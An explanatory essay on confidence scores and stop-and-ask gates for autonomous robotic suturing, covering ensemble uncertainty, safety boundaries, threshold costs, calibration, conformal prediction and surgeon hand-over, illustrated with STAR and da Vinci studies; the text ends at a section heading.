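*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimated epistemic uncertainty by training several models for the same job and measuring how much they disagreed. Each model was a diffusion policy. A policy is software that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. To train a diffusion policy, software adds random noise to recorded movements, and a neural network learns to predict what was added. In use, the network starts from a random movement and removes noise in 100 small steps, guided by the camera image and the position of the arm, until a usable movement is left. The policy plans eight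 timesteps ahead, carries out the first four and plans again.

The task, in a suturing simulator, was to bring a curved needle to a marked point on a phantom and insert it. Empleo and colleagues used about 100 demonstrations for training and about 33 more for validation. The "expert" demonstrator was a computer program with access to the exact positions of the needle and the entry point, which the policies lacked. The demonstrations therefore contained none of a surgeon's hesitations, but also none of a surgeon's ways of recovering from trouble.

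All the models learned from the same demonstrations, but each trained independently and ended up with different internal settings. Their plans nearly coincide in familiar situations, where the demonstrations establish the right movement, but scatter in unfamiliar ones. The robot follows the average of the plans, and the software takes the largest value in their covariance, a measure of scatter, as its uncertainty. A group of models used this way is called an ensemble. Its drawback is the computation needed to run every model at each step.

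A raw measure of scatter is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal, so Empleo and colleagues ran the policies in familiar scenes, recorded the uncertainty and fitted a bell curve to it. During a task, after the models have planned a movement and before the robot makes it, a likelihood-ratio test checks whether the latest value plausibly belongs to that curve. If it doesn't, the system treats the situation as out-of-distribution and releases control to the surgeon.

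Empleo and colleagues call the preparatory step calibration, but it only measures how much the models usually disagree. Calibration in the stronger sense would show that stated confidence matches observed success, for example that nine in ten stitches succeed at a given level of disagreement. The preparatory step doesn't show this because it doesn't require anyone to record whether the stitches succeeded.

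The trials changed one thing at a time in the simulator:

| Change | Runs | What the detector did |
|---|---|---|
| Needle dropped at timestep 8 | 12 | Flagged it at timestep 30 |
| Camera moved to a poor angle | 8 | Flagged it throughout |
| Phantom moved during the approach | 9 | Flagged some moves, mainly abrupt or large ones |
| Phantom moved after the needle went in | 27 | Flagged it around timestep 70 |

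The third row is encouraging because a detector that stopped the robot every time tissue moved would be useless in a patient who is breathing. The training data included many phantom positions, so a shifted phantom often looked like another starting position, and the policies followed it to the new place.

The dropped needle is more worrying. The robot continued for 22 timesteps with nothing in its gripper before the detector reacted. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the image barely changed because the phantom or the arm already hid most of the needle. If the robot ran at ten timesteps a second, the delay would be 2.2 seconds, and a gripper moving at 5 mm/s would travel 11 mm in that time. The real delay could be longer than the table shows, because the detector used the highest uncertainty across all the runs of a scenario, while a robot in an operating room would have only one run to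 use.

These trials also didn't test the release of control. Empleo and colleagues let the policies continue after each flag to see what would happen, and the policies often tried to correct themselves and insert the needle anyway. Releasing control at every flag might therefore have interrupted some stitches that were going to succeed. Finding out how many would require comparing the flags with the outcome of each stitch.

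Scatter can also be high when every model has a sound plan. Some models may plan a route to the left of an obstacle and others to the right. Both routes are fine, but their average runs straight into the obstacle, so the robot should stop. Scatter can also be high at the start of a stitch, when there are many good ways to approach the entry point, whereas near the tissue there is only one. The same amount of scatter can be harmless early in the approach and alarming at the end, so a designer should measure the normal amount separately for each motion in the stitch.

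Other groups have tried ensembles on different surgical tasks. Empleo and colleagues cite Thompson and colleagues (2025), who used them to detect failures early while a robot autonomously manipulated soft tissue.

### Five models that agree and are wrong

An ensemble measures how closely its models agree, but they can all make the same mistake. Suppose five models choose where the needle should enter the bowel, all trained on demonstrations where a dark ink dot marked the entry point. In today's operation, the ink dot has washed off, and a dark spot of dried blood lies 4 mm from the correct point. The table gives each model's choice as a distance in millimetres from the correct point, with choices on the other side counted as negative. The spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average.

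| Situation | Five choices (mm) | Average (mm) | Spread (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood spot mistaken for the dot | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| Faint dot in poor light | −1.0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0 | 0.71 |

If the models' normal spread on familiar tissue is about 0.1 mm, a gate would let the first stitch go ahead and stop the second. The first needle enters 4 mm off target, which is more than the 3 mm gap between stitches. The second would have gone in at exactly the right place, but only because the errors happened to cancel.

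Adding more models would not fix this. Fifty models trained on the same demonstrations would learn the same association between dark spots and entry points, and their agreement would look even more convincing. Agreement counts as evidence only if the models' errors are independent, and shared training data makes them dependent.

A designer can make the models' errors less alike by training each model on different demonstrations or, better, by giving one of them a different source of information. A spot of blood would not cause an error in a model that located the entry point by measuring from the previous stitch. The designer can also search for shared mistakes by placing false dots on a phantom and checking whether the spread rises. If the spread stays low while the needle goes to the wrong place, no cut-off on that score will catch the error.

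### A boundary that does not depend on the score

Since the detector can miss things, Empleo and colleagues added a control barrier function, a rule that limits the robot's velocity so it cannot leave a region somebody has marked as safe. The rule doesn't use the ensemble's uncertainty, so it still applies when all five models predict the same bad movement. It can also stay on while a surgeon is steering.

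The region in their design is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, placed around the point midway between where the needle enters the tissue and where it comes out. It prevents the robot from pulling the needle violently out of the wound once a stitch has begun. The software calculates a number h for the tool's position:

h = 1 − (x²/a² + y²/b² + z²/c²)

Here x, y and z are the tool's distances from the centre along three axes, and a, b and c are the ellipsoid's radii along those axes. The value of h is 1 at the centre, 0 on the surface and negative outside. The tool may move outward no faster than k × h, where k is a speed the designer chooses.

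If the region extends 10 mm in every direction, k is 10 mm/s, and the policy commands the tool to move straight outward at 5 mm/s, the rule changes nothing until the tool is about 7 mm from the centre. At 8 mm, h is 1 − 0.64, or 0.36, so the software cuts the outward speed to 3.6 mm/s. The limit falls to 1.9 mm/s at 9 mm and to zero at the surface. This gradual slowing is gentler on tissue than a hard stop. The rule does not limit movement back towards the centre.

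Mathematically, the rule guarantees that the tool stays inside the region if the robot's controller follows the corrected speed closely enough. Empleo and colleagues could test the rule only offline, on a recorded movement, because the simulator's control loop could not run faster than once a second. In that test, the corrected path stayed within the region while the original one left it. A real research version of the da Vinci, a widely used teleoperated surgical robot, accepts at least 100 commands a second, so speed should be less of an obstacle there. Its cables are a bigger concern because they stretch and slacken, so the software may calculate that the tool is inside the boundary when it is slightly outside. A designer can allow for that by shrinking the region by the largest expected position error.

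Someone also has to draw the region and keep it in the right place as the tissue moves. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the surgeon could draw it on a screen, or that the team could define it before the operation and use computer vision to align it with the patient. Even a perfectly placed boundary only limits how far a mistake can go. In the blood-spot example, a 10 mm region would still contain an entry point that was 4 mm off.

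### Confidence that adjusts how much the robot helps

Another approach is to recognise what the surgeon is doing and help with it. *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built on the research version of the da Vinci. The surgeon steers throughout. The software classifies the last three seconds of hand and instrument movement as positioning the needle, pushing it through, pulling the thread, handing the needle over, or something else, and then selects a target that suits the gesture. While the surgeon pushes the needle, for example, the robot resists drift along the wound, which could tear the tissue, and leaves the other directions free.

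Another part estimates where the surgeon's hand is heading from the force on the controls, and combines that with the robot's target:

combined target = λ × robot's target + (1 − λ) × surgeon's predicted target

The confidence λ (lambda) sets how strongly the robot helps. Suppose the surgeon's hand drifts 2 mm along the wound during the push. With λ at 0.8, the combined target is 0.4 mm off the planned line. With λ at 0.5 it is 1 mm off, and at 0 the robot goes wherever the surgeon steers.

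λ rates the camera tracking, although the paper's title might suggest that it measures how sure the robot is about the surgeon's intention. One visual marker sits on the needle holder at the tip of an instrument and another on the phantom. At each timestep, the software counts a success if it detects at least one marker and a failure if it detects neither. A Bayesian method updates λ as these observations arrive, dividing the weighted successes by the weighted total. If the success and failure tallies both start at 1 and every observation counts equally, eight successes and two failures give 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75.

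A long record of success makes this kind of score slow to fall. After 100 successes, ten failures in a row would lower it only to 101 ÷ 112, or 0.90, even though the robot can no longer detect either marker. The usual remedies are to give failures more weight or to discard old observations. Hu and colleagues tuned the weights by trial and favoured recent observations.

Hu and colleagues ran two user studies on a phantom made from a 1 mm layer of silicone. Participants used a flat screen with a 50-millisecond delay, which made the task harder than on a normal console. In the first study, eight people with no experience of the robot, four with assistance and four without, brought a needle to four entry points and inserted it. Assistance reduced the average time from 61.9 to 36.1 seconds. This study did not test the confidence score, because λ rose from 0 to 0.8 on a preset ramp to give all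 assisted participants the same help.

In the second study, seven novices, a medical student and a neurosurgeon each made four stitches with and without the full system. None had used a surgical robot before, and each trained for eight 20-minute sessions.

| Measure | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' total time | 892 s | 653 s |
| Neurosurgeon's total time | 1,162 s | 874 s |
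| Novices' error in needle angle during the push | 28.8° | 7.3° |
| Neurosurgeon's error in needle angle during the push | 34.5° | 2.2° |

The novices also reported less effort and felt that they had performed better. The improvement in needle angle is striking, but λ may have contributed little to it, because participants could press a pedal to make the robot turn the needle perpendicular to the wound by itself. With assistance, the student took slightly longer to push the needle through (48 seconds against 42) but finished the whole row faster.

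The gesture classifier was less accurate with new people. It was trained on ten recordings of one experienced user and was right 81% of the time on that person's movements, but only about 65% of the time with the novices and 67% with the neurosurgeon. When it picks the wrong gesture, the robot may help the surgeon move towards the wrong target, and λ doesn't fall because the markers are still in view. Hu and colleagues found it better to keep λ below 1, which leaves the surgeon some ability to overrule the robot.

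This system blends the robot's control with the surgeon's. As λ falls, the robot helps less and the surgeon's hand counts for more, but the robot never stops to ask for input. That is reasonable when the surgeon is already steering. During an autonomous subtask, however, a drop in λ from 0.8 to 0.3 would give 70% of the influence to a hand that isn't aiming at anything. An autonomous robot should stop when its tracking is poor, so a designer who reuses this score needs to add a cut-off below which the robot enters a safe state.

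### Which faults each score would catch

An assessor learns more from comparing the scores on the same bowel stitch than from asking which one is best. The table shows how each design, as its developers describe it, would respond to four faults. The entries are inferences, except for the ensemble's response to a dropped needle, which Empleo and colleagues observed.

| Fault | Performance model | Ensemble disagreement | Camera tracking |
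|---|---|---|---|
| Blood hides the line of stitches | Yes, if the tests included blood and the software can measure how much is hidden | Probably, if the training images had no blood | Only if both markers disappear |
| The gripper drops the needle | Only if the software tracks the needle itself | Yes, but late | No, because the markers are on the holder and the phantom |
| All the models mistake a blood spot for the entry point | No | No | No |
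| The needle passes through one layer of bowel instead of two | No | Only if it makes the scene look unfamiliar | No |

The last two faults can go undetected by every score because the robot's view of the scene looks normal. A different measurement might reveal them. For instance, the force on the needle might differ between one layer and two, and an ultrasound probe might show the needle's depth. Otherwise the surgeon has to see the mistake and release the pedal.

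Combining scores helps only with faults that at least one of them can detect. For each fault in the risk analysis, an assessor should ask which measurement would change if that fault occurred. If none would, the designer shouldn't count the confidence gate as protection against it.

Researchers developed the performance model on pig fat, the ensemble in a simulator and the tracking score on silicone. None of these three scores comes from a trial on patients. Work on living animals has so far concentrated on stitch quality. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, gives STAR's joining of bowel in four pigs as the most advanced preclinical example of an autonomous subtask, and reports that its needle placement, stitch spacing and bite size were more consistent than those of expert surgeons. Good stitches are evidence that the robot can sew, but to judge a confidence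 score, researchers also need some bad stitches and a record of the score just before each one.

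## Setting the confidence threshold

The designer chooses a threshold, the confidence score below which the robot must stop and ask the surgeon. If the threshold is too low, the robot places bad stitches without asking. If it is too high, the surgeon answers so many requests that sewing by hand would be quicker. To choose well, the designer has to know how often stitches with a given score succeed, and how much worse a bad stitch is than an interruption.

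### Checking the score against results

To check a score's calibration, or how well it matches the observed rate of success, an assessor needs held-out cases, meaning stitches that the developers didn't use to build or tune the system. The assessor groups them by score and counts the successes. A check on 400 stitches might look like this:

| Score | Stitches | Average score | Placed well | Success rate |
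|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 200 | 0.98 | 188 | 94% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 100 | 0.93 | 87 | 87% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 60 | 0.85 | 48 | 80% |
| Below 0.80 | 40 | 0.65 | 26 | 65% |

The gap between score and success rate averages about 0.04 across all the stitches. The gap is serious in the top row, where the robot will place stitches without asking anyone. The average score there is 0.98, which implies two bad stitches in 100, but the robot made six.

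A small group of stitches gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the top row held only 20 stitches and 19 went well, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. Stitches in the same piece of bowel also tend to succeed or fail together, so the assessor should hold out whole specimens or patients, not individual stitches. During the check, the robot has to finish the low-scoring stitches too, on a phantom or excised tissue, because the assessor can't tell whether a stitch would have failed if the gate stops it.

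When the check reveals a consistent error, software can correct it by converting each raw score to the success rate observed at that score, so that 0.98 becomes 0.94. Disagreement among models can be converted to a probability in the same way. The designer records the disagreement before each test stitch and fits a curve relating it to how often the stitches succeed. Empleo and colleagues note that ensembles have mostly given better calibrated estimates than other methods, but each robot still needs its own check.

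A calibrated score can also be useless. If 5% of stitches are bad and the software scores every stitch 0.95, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the bad stitches from the good ones.

### Weighing a bad stitch against an interruption

Once the score is a believable probability, the threshold follows from four quantities. Let p be the chance that the next action succeeds, H the cost of a bad action, A the cost of asking the surgeon, and q the chance that the surgeon, once asked, prevents the harm. The expected costs are:

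cost of going ahead = (1 − p) × H

cost of asking = A + (1 − q) × (1 − p) × H

The second line includes A because the interruption always takes time, and the remaining term because the surgeon sometimes fails to prevent the harm. Subtracting one line from the other shows that asking is worthwhile when q(1 − p)H is greater than A. Rearranged for p, the rule is to ask when

p < 1 − A ÷ (qH)

Suppose a bad stitch takes 20 minutes to find, remove and replace, and a request takes one minute.

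| Chance that the surgeon prevents the harm (q) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0 (never ask) |

A less effective surgeon lowers the threshold because each request still takes a minute but prevents less harm, so asking is worthwhile only when the stitch is more likely to fail. For a stitch with a 0.92 chance of success, going ahead has an expected loss of 1.6 minutes. If the surgeon always prevents the harm, the expected loss from asking is 1 minute, so the robot should ask. If the surgeon prevents it half the time, the expected loss from asking is 1.8 minutes, so the robot should go ahead.

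The arithmetic is correct, but the expected loss has risen from 1 minute to 1.6. A low q is therefore a sign of a problem in the whole system, not a reason to ask the surgeon less often. The surgeon may have a poor view of the needle or too little time to judge it, or the on-screen message may not explain what is wrong. Needless requests can also wear down the surgeon's attention. If a designer measures q at 0.5 and lowers the threshold, there will be fewer interruptions, which can look like progress, but also more bad stitches. It would be better to find out why the surgeon misses half the problems. If nothing raises q, the team should reconsider whether the robot should do this step at all.

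The formula assumes that a surgeon never spoils a stitch that would have gone well. If surgeons sometimes do, the designer should add the expected loss to A.

H is the hardest of the four to estimate. Twenty minutes may be fair for a bad stitch that somebody notices and replaces, but an unnoticed one can let bowel contents leak into the abdomen. If the designer sets H at 200 minutes to reflect that risk, the threshold with a fully effective surgeon becomes 0.995. Checking calibration at that level means distinguishing five bad stitches in 1,000 from ten, which takes thousands of test stitches. Without that evidence, the designer can't rely on the score to decide which stitches the surgeon can leave unchecked.

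*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm of a needless request differently, as the chance that it causes a failure somewhere else, for example because the surgeon was helping another patient. By that measure, setting A at one minute and H at 20 amounts to assuming that one needless request in 20 causes a failure.

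### Counting requests and misses

The cost formula gives the threshold for a single action. To see how the threshold would affect the surgeon and patient, the designer has to count errors over many actions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 stitches would be bad, and that the gate flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones.

| | Robot asks | Robot goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Stitch would be bad | 45 | 5 |
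| Stitch would be good | 95 | 855 |

The surgeon gets 140 requests, about three in every row of 20 stitches, and two-thirds of them are needless. The gate is still worth having, because without it the 50 bad stitches would add 1,000 minutes. If the surgeon always prevents the harm when alerted, the requests take 140 minutes and the five bad stitches the gate misses add another 100.

Five misses in 1,000 is 0.5% per stitch. If misses are independent, the chance of at least one in a join of 20 stitches is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. Without the gate, the chance of at least one bad stitch would be 64%. With the gate, it is 43% if the surgeon prevents only half the harm after the robot's request, so the gate's benefit depends heavily on what happens after that request.

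Misses may well not be independent. If a washed-off ink mark causes them, one patient may have several while most have none. The chance that a given join contains a miss is then lower than 9.5%, but the joins that do contain one tend to contain several.

Thompson and colleagues counted the same four outcomes on a real robot. The research version of the da Vinci pulled pieces of chicken and bovine tissue into a chosen shape, guided by five models trained in simulation. The models' disagreement at any one moment barely separated successes from failures, but its change over the first step did. In successful trials the disagreement usually fell further. The robot therefore asked for help if disagreement about position had not dropped by at least 0.310, or disagreement about rotation by at least 0.487. Thompson and colleagues chose these values from 30 trials and then ran 40 new ones:

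| What triggers a request | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless requests | Successes left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 19 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Rotation | 19 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Either | 20 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

On its own, the robot would have failed in 21 of the 40 trials. With the position threshold and a person taking over on request, it failed in two. Using both thresholds prevented one more failure but added six requests, five of them unnecessary. That is worthwhile only if a failure takes up more time than six requests. It does here, since a failure takes up 20 minutes and a request takes up one, but a difference of one failure in 40 trials could be luck.

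The position threshold triggered 23 requests, of which 19 were justified. That proportion would be much lower for a robot that seldom fails. If 50 of 1,000 stitches would be bad, the same error rates would produce about 45 justified requests and 200 needless ones. An assessor who reads that most requests were justified should therefore check how often the robot failed in the trials.

The assumed 5% is uncertain. Saeidi and colleagues reported that STAR placed its bowel stitches correctly at the first attempt 83.05% of the time. A failed first attempt doesn't always leave a bad stitch, because there may be time to try again. If every failed first attempt did count as a bad stitch, there would be about 170 bad stitches in 1,000, and a gate that flagged 90% of the bad stitches and 10% of the good ones would miss 17 bad ones.

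The number of checks also matters. Empleo and colleagues set the test in their detector at a significance level of 0.05, so it should wrongly flag a familiar scene about one time in 20. Their policies plan again every four timesteps, so a stitch lasting 80 timesteps would include 20 tests. If those tests were independent, 64% of ordinary stitches would trigger at least one request. The real figure would be lower because successive camera images are very similar, but a developer should still state the rate of needless requests per stitch, since the rate per check can make interruptions seem much rarer than they are for the surgeon.

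### A gate tested on vaginal cuff closure

Kam, Saeidi and colleagues (2021) tested a confidence threshold on a complete row of stitches in *A Confidence-Based Supervised-Autonomous Control Strategy for Robotic Vaginal Cuff Closure*. Their robot, STAR, closed synthetic models of the vaginal cuff, the opening left at the top of the vagina after a surgeon removes the uterus. The threshold applied to the predicted success of each planned stitch. When STAR was highly confident that it could place the stitch unaided, it did so. Otherwise it prompted the operator, who could adjust the suture's position.

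The prediction of whether STAR would succeed alone was right 94.74% of the time. The operator intervened in 25% of stitches, and with that help STAR placed 98.1% correctly, compared with 85.4% when it worked alone. Its stitch spacing was 1.6 times as consistent as an experienced surgeon's manual work, and the size of its bites of tissue was 1.8 times as consistent.

The improvement from 85.4% to 98.1% is the most useful result here. For every 100 stitches, 25 interventions prevent about 13 bad ones. Intervening is therefore worthwhile if a bad stitch is more than about twice as bad as asking the surgeon to intervene, a condition that is easy to meet.

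The 94.74% accuracy is less impressive than it appears. If STAR succeeds alone 85.4% of the time, a program that always predicted success would be right 85.4% of the time while detecting no failures. In the 1,000-stitch example, the same program would be right 95% of the time, while the gate, which catches nine in ten bad stitches, is right only 90%. Accuracy counts a missed failure and a needless request equally, so an assessor should ask for separate counts of each.

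Those counts are hard to reconstruct for STAR. *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes the 25% in the earlier experiment as failed placements, 13 of 52 planned stitches. If all 13 would have failed, every request was necessary. But if STAR could place 85.4% alone, only about eight of the 52 would have failed, and at least five requests were needless. The percentages probably don't all come from the same stitches, because 51 out of 52 gives 98.1%, but no whole number out of 52 gives 85.4% or 94.74%.

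The 2023 system reduced the need for help by improving the robot instead of moving the threshold. The old planner chose where to place each stitch but kept the tool at a fixed angle, so the tissue edge often didn't fit into the tool's jaw. The new planner also adjusts the angle to minimise collisions between tool and tissue. In a test that brought the tool to each planned point without firing the needle, it succeeded at 35 of 36 points (97%), compared with 66% for the old planner. Over four complete closures, STAR placed 97.7% of stitches without manual adjustment, up from 75%. The one exception was at a fold in the tissue where the needle could not have gone in correctly.

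The threshold also needs rechecking when the robot improves. When few stitches fail, nearly all the requests from a gate that flags 10% of good stitches are needless, and the designer may need a score that better separates good stitches from bad ones.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold from test cases so that one kind of error stays below a chosen rate. It doesn't require the score to be a calibrated probability, so it also works on raw disagreement among models. For a confidence gate, the error to limit is usually a miss, in which the gate fails to flag a mistake.

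Suppose the designer has recorded the confidence score just before each of 99 bad stitches and will tolerate missing 10% of future bad stitches. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 90th, and the robot asks whenever a score is at or below that value. If the next bad stitch comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. Ninety of those positions are at or below the threshold, so the gate has at least a 90% chance of catching the stitch. In general, with n bad stitches and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For the 50 bad stitches in the earlier example, the threshold is the 46th score.

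The guarantee covers only misses. If the score had nothing to do with success, the method would still catch 90% of the bad stitches, but it would also stop about 90% of the good ones. A stricter guarantee requires more examples of failure. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 bad stitches, and if one stitch in 20 is bad, the robot has to place about 2,000 to produce them. The 10% miss rate is an average over all the sets of test stitches the designer might have collected, so a threshold based on one particular set of 99 bad stitches could easily have a true miss rate of 6% or 14%.

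The argument depends on the new stitch's score being equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and it fails when patients differ from those in the calibration set. Suppose all 99 bad stitches came from healthy bowel and the next patient's bowel is scarred from radiotherapy. If the software mistakes a scar for the planned entry point, bad stitches may get high scores, and the gate could miss 30% or 60% of them. The method no longer limits the miss rate, because its premise is no longer true, and it doesn't detect that anything has changed.

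Moving to a new kind of tissue can also violate the condition. The synthetic cuff in the 2023 STAR study was 5 mm thick. Kam and colleagues warn that small bowel is less than 2 mm thick, so their camera would capture 60% fewer points along its edge. A threshold set using cuff stitches would have no guarantee on small bowel. Even among similar patients, 99 bad stitches from five people are weaker evidence than 99 from 99 people, because stitches in the same person share tissue and lighting.

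Thompson and colleagues saw that thresholds can transfer unpredictably, although they did not set theirs by conformal prediction. The values they chose on chicken worked on bovine tissue without adjustment. They then tried a two-arm task in which a person steered one arm throughout. In ten trials, the position threshold triggered seven requests when only one was necessary, while the rotation threshold triggered only the necessary one. This change of task produced extra requests, but a different change could have caused necessary requests to be missed.

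Some versions of conformal prediction adjust the threshold as results come in, and Empleo and colleagues cite one that does so in real time. In surgery, though, results may come too late for this, because a leak from a bad stitch may not show until days after the operation.

### Thresholds that change with the situation

When the score hovers around a single threshold, the robot repeatedly gains and loses permission. If the threshold is 0.95, for example, successive readings of 0.96, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.94 change its permission each time. If each request takes one minute, a few of these changes take more time than the problem they might prevent.

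The usual way to prevent repeated stopping and starting is to set two thresholds, a lower one for stopping and a higher one for becoming eligible to continue. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.97, the robot stops at the first reading of 0.94 and can't continue until the score reaches 0.97. Even then, it should wait for the surgeon to press the pedal again.

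The designer should set the stopping threshold at the value the costs justify and the threshold for resuming above it. If the justified value is 0.95, for example, thresholds of 0.94 and 0.96 would let the robot continue at 0.945, when it should ask the surgeon. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the confidence score's normal variation in an unchanging scene, which engineers can measure by running the software while nothing moves. If the gap is much wider than that, the robot will stay stopped after the problem has cleared.

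The threshold should also depend on whether the surgeon can undo the next action. Moving a needle through open space towards the bowel is reversible, because if the robot goes to the wrong place without touching anything, it can back away and try again. With H at two minutes and A at one, the threshold for a fully effective surgeon is only 0.5. For driving the needle through the bowel wall, H is still 20 minutes and the threshold is still 0.95. For cutting a duct or a blood vessel, which nobody can simply undo, H might be 200 minutes or far more, and the threshold 0.995 or higher.

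The approach can also provide evidence for the next decision. When STAR brings its tool to the tissue, it can check whether the tissue's edge fits into the jaw before it fires the needle. A designer can therefore allow the approach at a low confidence score, then recalculate the score at the tissue and apply the strict threshold there. The 2023 system was more cautious and required a person to approve every step, including the approach, the firing of the needle and the tightening of the thread.

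Stopping halfway through the bowel wall is worse than stopping before the needle enters, because the tissue drags on the needle while the surgeon decides. If that raises A from one minute to five and H stays at 20, the threshold drops to 0.75, and the robot should finish some stitches even when its confidence would have been too low to start them. The strictest check should therefore come just before the needle goes in, when the surgeon can still take as long as necessary to answer.

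## Combining the two gates and handing control back

When either gate stops the robot, somebody has to decide whether the robot carries on, the surgeon takes over or the plan needs redoing. A designer can set out these possibilities as a list of the robot's states and the events that move it between them, and an assessor can check each line against the actual robot.

### Five states and the events between them

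The robot is idle when it has no approved plan. Once the surgeon approves one, the robot waits for the surgeon to press the pedal. It can then be running, paused partway, or under the surgeon's direct control.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Surgeon approves the plan on the screen | Plan approved |
| Plan approved | Surgeon makes a fresh press while the score is high enough | Running |
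| Plan approved | Tissue moves beyond the approved tolerance | Idle |
| Running | Robot finishes the stitch | Plan approved, or idle after the last stitch |
| Running | Foot lifts, score drops too low, surgeon grips the hand controls, or a fault appears | Paused |
| Paused | Surgeon deals with the cause, sees the next movement and makes a fresh press | Running |
| Paused, tool clear of tissue | Plan no longer fits | Idle |
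| Idle, plan approved or paused | Surgeon takes the hand controls | Surgeon in control |
| Surgeon in control | Surgeon lets go and the robot measures the tissue again | Plan approved if the plan still fits, otherwise idle |

The robot keeps running only while the plan is valid, the pedal is down, the score is above the stopping threshold and there is no fault. If the surgeon presses the pedal just as the score drops, the stop should take priority. After a power failure, the robot should restart idle because the tissue may have moved while it was off.

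A low score may never recover by itself. The surgeon can then adjust the stitch, sew it by hand, or tell the robot to go ahead anyway. Permission to go ahead should cover only that stitch, because it is the only one the surgeon has looked at.

The table has no direct transition from "surgeon in control" to "running", because sewing a stitch by hand pulls on the bowel and leaves the robot's map of it out of date.

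### Either can stop the robot, but only the surgeon can start it

Every line that ends in "Running" includes a press by the surgeon, but either the surgeon or the software can end the running state alone. The rule makes sense because an unwanted start can put a needle or blade in the wrong place, which is worse than the minute usually lost to an unwanted stop.

The rule is harder to defend when stopping itself does harm. Suppose the robot is pinching a bleeding vessel shut when the score drops. If "stop" means cutting power to the gripper, the jaws may open and let the bleeding resume. An electrosurgical tool has the opposite problem, because if the arm freezes with the current on, it burns deeper in one spot. The rule still works in both cases if stopping means ending permission for the planned movement and entering a safe state chosen for that tool, such as keeping the gripper closed or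 turning the current off.

When a patient coughs, the abdomen jerks towards the stationary needle, and the least harmful response may be to pull the needle back a centimetre at once. This case is harder because the robot would be starting a new movement without the surgeon pressing anything. The designer can allow it only as a listed exception that the surgeon approves with the plan, with fixed limits on distance and force. If the list grows long, the robot is effectively starting movements on its own.

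If the confidence score falls too low, the robot can sometimes finish passing the needle through the bowel wall before it stops. But it should stop immediately when the surgeon's foot comes off the pedal, because the software can't detect why the surgeon lifted it.

### How STAR and its operator shared the work

The STAR bowel study gives the fullest account of a person and a robot dividing a row of stitches. Saeidi and colleagues used two robot arms, one holding a motorised suturing tool and the other a camera. A surgeon hung the two cut ends of bowel from temporary stitches and put fluorescent markers at the corners. Images of moving tissue came out blurred, so software tracked the markers to find the pause between breaths. It then generated two plans, one with evenly spaced stitches and one with extra stitches at the corners, where a tight seal is harder to get.

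The operator picked a plan. For each stitch, STAR moved to the planned point, fired the needle, waited for an assistant to clear the loose thread, and tightened it. Then it took another picture. If any marker had moved more than 3 mm, STAR prompted the operator to generate and approve a new plan; otherwise, it indicated that the old plan was still usable. The limit was based on the tool's size: 3 mm is more than half the width of its jaw, so after a shift that large, a stitch placed on the old plan would probably be misplaced.

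The team tested this on synthetic bowel that a motor moved back and forth by 3 mm, 14 times a minute, to imitate breathing. They deformed each sample three times by loosening and retightening the temporary stitches. Four surgeons did the same job both by steering a da Vinci robot and by using hand-held keyhole instruments.

| | STAR | Steered da Vinci | Hand-held instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5 | 4 | 4 |
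| Stitches | 118 | 139 | 111 |
| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Variation in stitch spacing | 26% | 41% | 45% |
| Average time per sample | 55.4 min | 32.0 min | 51.1 min |

STAR's figure of 83% right at the first attempt reflects the 20 corrections it needed, 12 of them at corners. Each time, the operator interrupted the robot, shifted the tool and restarted the plan. The shifts averaged 3.1 mm, about the same as the planned 3 mm gap between stitches, and the largest was 6.0 mm.

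The 3 mm rule could not have caught most of these errors, because it detects tissue movement, and the causes included small planning errors, a badly positioned tool and bites that were too shallow. The operator had to spot these errors on the screen. Saeidi and colleagues planned to add a sensor at the tool's tip to check that both layers of bowel were in the jaw before the needle fired, so the operator would no longer have to make that check.

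Replanning and supervision took 19.7 minutes per sample, or about 50 seconds for each of roughly 24 stitches. This was most of the 23-minute gap between STAR and the steered robot. If each uncorrected stitch would have added the 20 minutes assumed earlier, the four corrections per sample saved 80 minutes, against the 20 spent on replanning and supervision. Surgeons steering the robot still finished sooner, in 32 minutes, with no plan to approve. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much the more even stitches reduce leaks in patients, which a test on synthetic bowel can't establish.

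In four live pigs, the team gave the operator more tasks, including fine-tuning the tool's starting position and approving the needle's firing. STAR placed 86 stitches and the operator adjusted 29 of them, so only 66% were right the first time. The average adjustment grew to 3.9 mm and the largest to 8.2 mm. Swollen tissue sometimes did not fit in the jaw, and the tool bent under pressure from the port in the abdominal wall. The operation took 62 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes in the one pig that a surgeon stitched. The surgeon also had to reposition the needle nine times in 21 stitches. After a week, the bowel had healed about equally well in both groups. A designer who used the synthetic results to set staffing or the threshold would have expected half as many interventions per stitch as were needed in the pigs.

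### Approving a plan or holding a pedal

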